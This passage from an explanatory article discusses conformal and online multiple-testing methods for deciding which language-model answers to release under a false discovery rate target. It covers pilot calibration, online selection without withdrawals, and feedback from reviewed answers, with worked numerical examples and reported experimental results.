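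The developer can detect such a change only by having new answers graded. Choi analyses a pilot, in which people grade the answers to a random sample of the new questions before the system handles the rest. Calibrating on the pilot alone restores the guarantee, whatever has changed since the developer graded the old answers. But with 100 graded answers and a 10% target, the system must release either at least about a tenth of the batch or nothing.

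Adding the wrong answers from the old calibration set gives finer p-values, but is valid only if wrong answers have the same score distribution in both populations. Choi offers a correction for when they don't, but the corrected method never releases an answer that the pilot alone would have withheld, so adding the old answers has no benefit. The developer must also choose between the two methods in advance, because running both and keeping the larger release would invalidate the guarantee.

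### Answers that are due before the batch is complete

Conformal selection sets its cutoff after seeing the whole batch, but a user may need an answer immediately. The system could rerun it as each question arrives, but this can reverse earlier decisions. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* gives an example with a 10% target. If the first answer has a p-value of 0.10, the system releases it. If the second has a p-value of 0.20, neither answer meets its new bound, and the system withdraws the first.

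The paper's method can release an answer that it first withheld, but it never withdraws a released answer. The "accept-to-reject" in its name refers to the null hypothesis that an answer is wrong. The method withholds an answer while it accepts this hypothesis and releases the answer once it rejects the hypothesis.

The method gives the t-th answer a fixed share γₜ of the error allowance α, and the shares add up to at most one. After each arrival, it finds the largest k for which at least k of the answers so far have p-values at or below their own bounds, kαγₜ. It then releases the answers that meet their bounds. The ordinary procedure gives each answer in a batch of m a share of 1/m, which shrinks as the batch grows. With fixed shares, a new arrival can loosen the bounds but not tighten them.

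Suppose two questions have equal shares, the target is 10%, and the first p-value is again 0.10. The system withholds the first answer because its bound is 0.05. If the second answer has a p-value of 0.08, both p-values meet the bound of 0.10 for releasing two answers, so the system releases both.

The FDR is at or below the target at each step if the new answers are exchangeable with the calibration answers. The method does not adjust for changes in the questions or use feedback.

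The language-model tests used LLaMA-2-13B-chat, with 400 answers for training the confidence score, 400 for calibration and a stream of 200 test questions. On TriviaQA, the average false discovery proportion over 100 runs was below every target after 50, 100, 150 and 200 questions. The paper also reports high power on TriviaQA and FDR control on CoQA. But the targets went up to 80%, and this model got at most about a quarter of the TriviaQA questions wrong in the Conformal Alignment tests, so many of the targets were easy to meet. The paper compares the system only with an online Bonferroni correction, so the results don't show how much power the system loses by not waiting for the full batch.

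Long streams are also difficult. In the main experiments, the first answer gets 1% of the allowance and each later answer gets 99% of the previous answer's share. With 400 calibration answers and a 10% target, the 1,000th answer could pass with the smallest non-randomised p-value only if the system released more than 50,000 answers. The system would almost stop releasing new answers long before the 1,000th. Making the shares decline more slowly postpones this but reduces power early in the stream.

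### Withdrawing an answer after someone has used it

Withdrawing an answer prevents harm only if nobody has acted on it. A hospital could remove an automated report from a queue before a doctor opens it. If a doctor has already used the report to treat a patient, a correction may still help, but the release counts as an error.

Rerunning the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the FDR only for the answers still on the list. If a system releases ten wrong answers and withdraws them all before the last question arrives, its final false discovery proportion may be zero, even though users had already received those answers. A developer who allows withdrawals should therefore measure the error rate among all answers ever released.

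Late releases cause a milder problem. A chemist may still find it useful to return to a compound weeks later, but a chat user whose question has already gone to a person may no longer need the model's answer. When measuring power, a chat service should count only answers that arrive in time to be useful.

### Feedback from reviewed answers

In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) use reviews of earlier answers to release more of the later ones. They give each answer its own p-value cutoff and decide immediately whether to release it. Without feedback, the cutoffs used so far can total at most α times the number of answers released.

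With a 10% target and ten releases, the cutoffs can add up to at most 1. Suppose they already add up to 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for future answers. Reviewers then find that the model was right on questions whose cutoffs add up to 0.5. Releasing those answers could not have been an error, so the system can reuse that 0.5 and has 0.6 left.

Wrong answers found in review also join the calibration set, and the system ranks each new answer against all the wrong answers found so far. The proof assumes that reviewers grade every answer before the next decision and that wrong answers are exchangeable. The share of wrong answers may therefore rise or fall, as long as the distribution of their scores stays the same. In a simulation where the share of acceptable cases varied between 0 and 50%, the FDR stayed within a 5% target.

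The finite-sample guarantee covers a version of selective risk that counts a stream with no releases as having one release, which avoids the impossibility result for ordinary selective risk. The guarantee applies only to a cautious variant of the method, in which only confirmed wrong releases add to the allowance. Lu and colleagues leave finite-sample control of the FDR open.

The method was tested on four real datasets, none involving language models. At a 30% false discovery rate target, its best version selected 30.8% of the suitable job candidates, compared with 0.1% for the best method without feedback. On diabetes screening, the figures were 16.3% and 2.2%. These comparisons overstate the benefit of reusing the allowance, because the feedback methods also learned which of three scores to use, while the strongest competitor picked one at random. The versions that produced these results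 also lack the guarantee, which only the more cautious versions have.

A language-model service may not get such complete feedback. If people answer only the withheld questions, the developer mostly gets grades for low-scoring answers. In the earlier example with 19 wrong calibration answers, the new answer's p-value among wrong answers was 9/20, or 0.45. If 80 low-scoring wrong answers from withheld questions then join the calibration set, the p-value falls to 9/100, or 0.09, even though none of the added grades are for high-scoring answers. To avoid this bias, the developer can have people grade a random sample of all answers, including released ones, and add only that sample to the calibration set.
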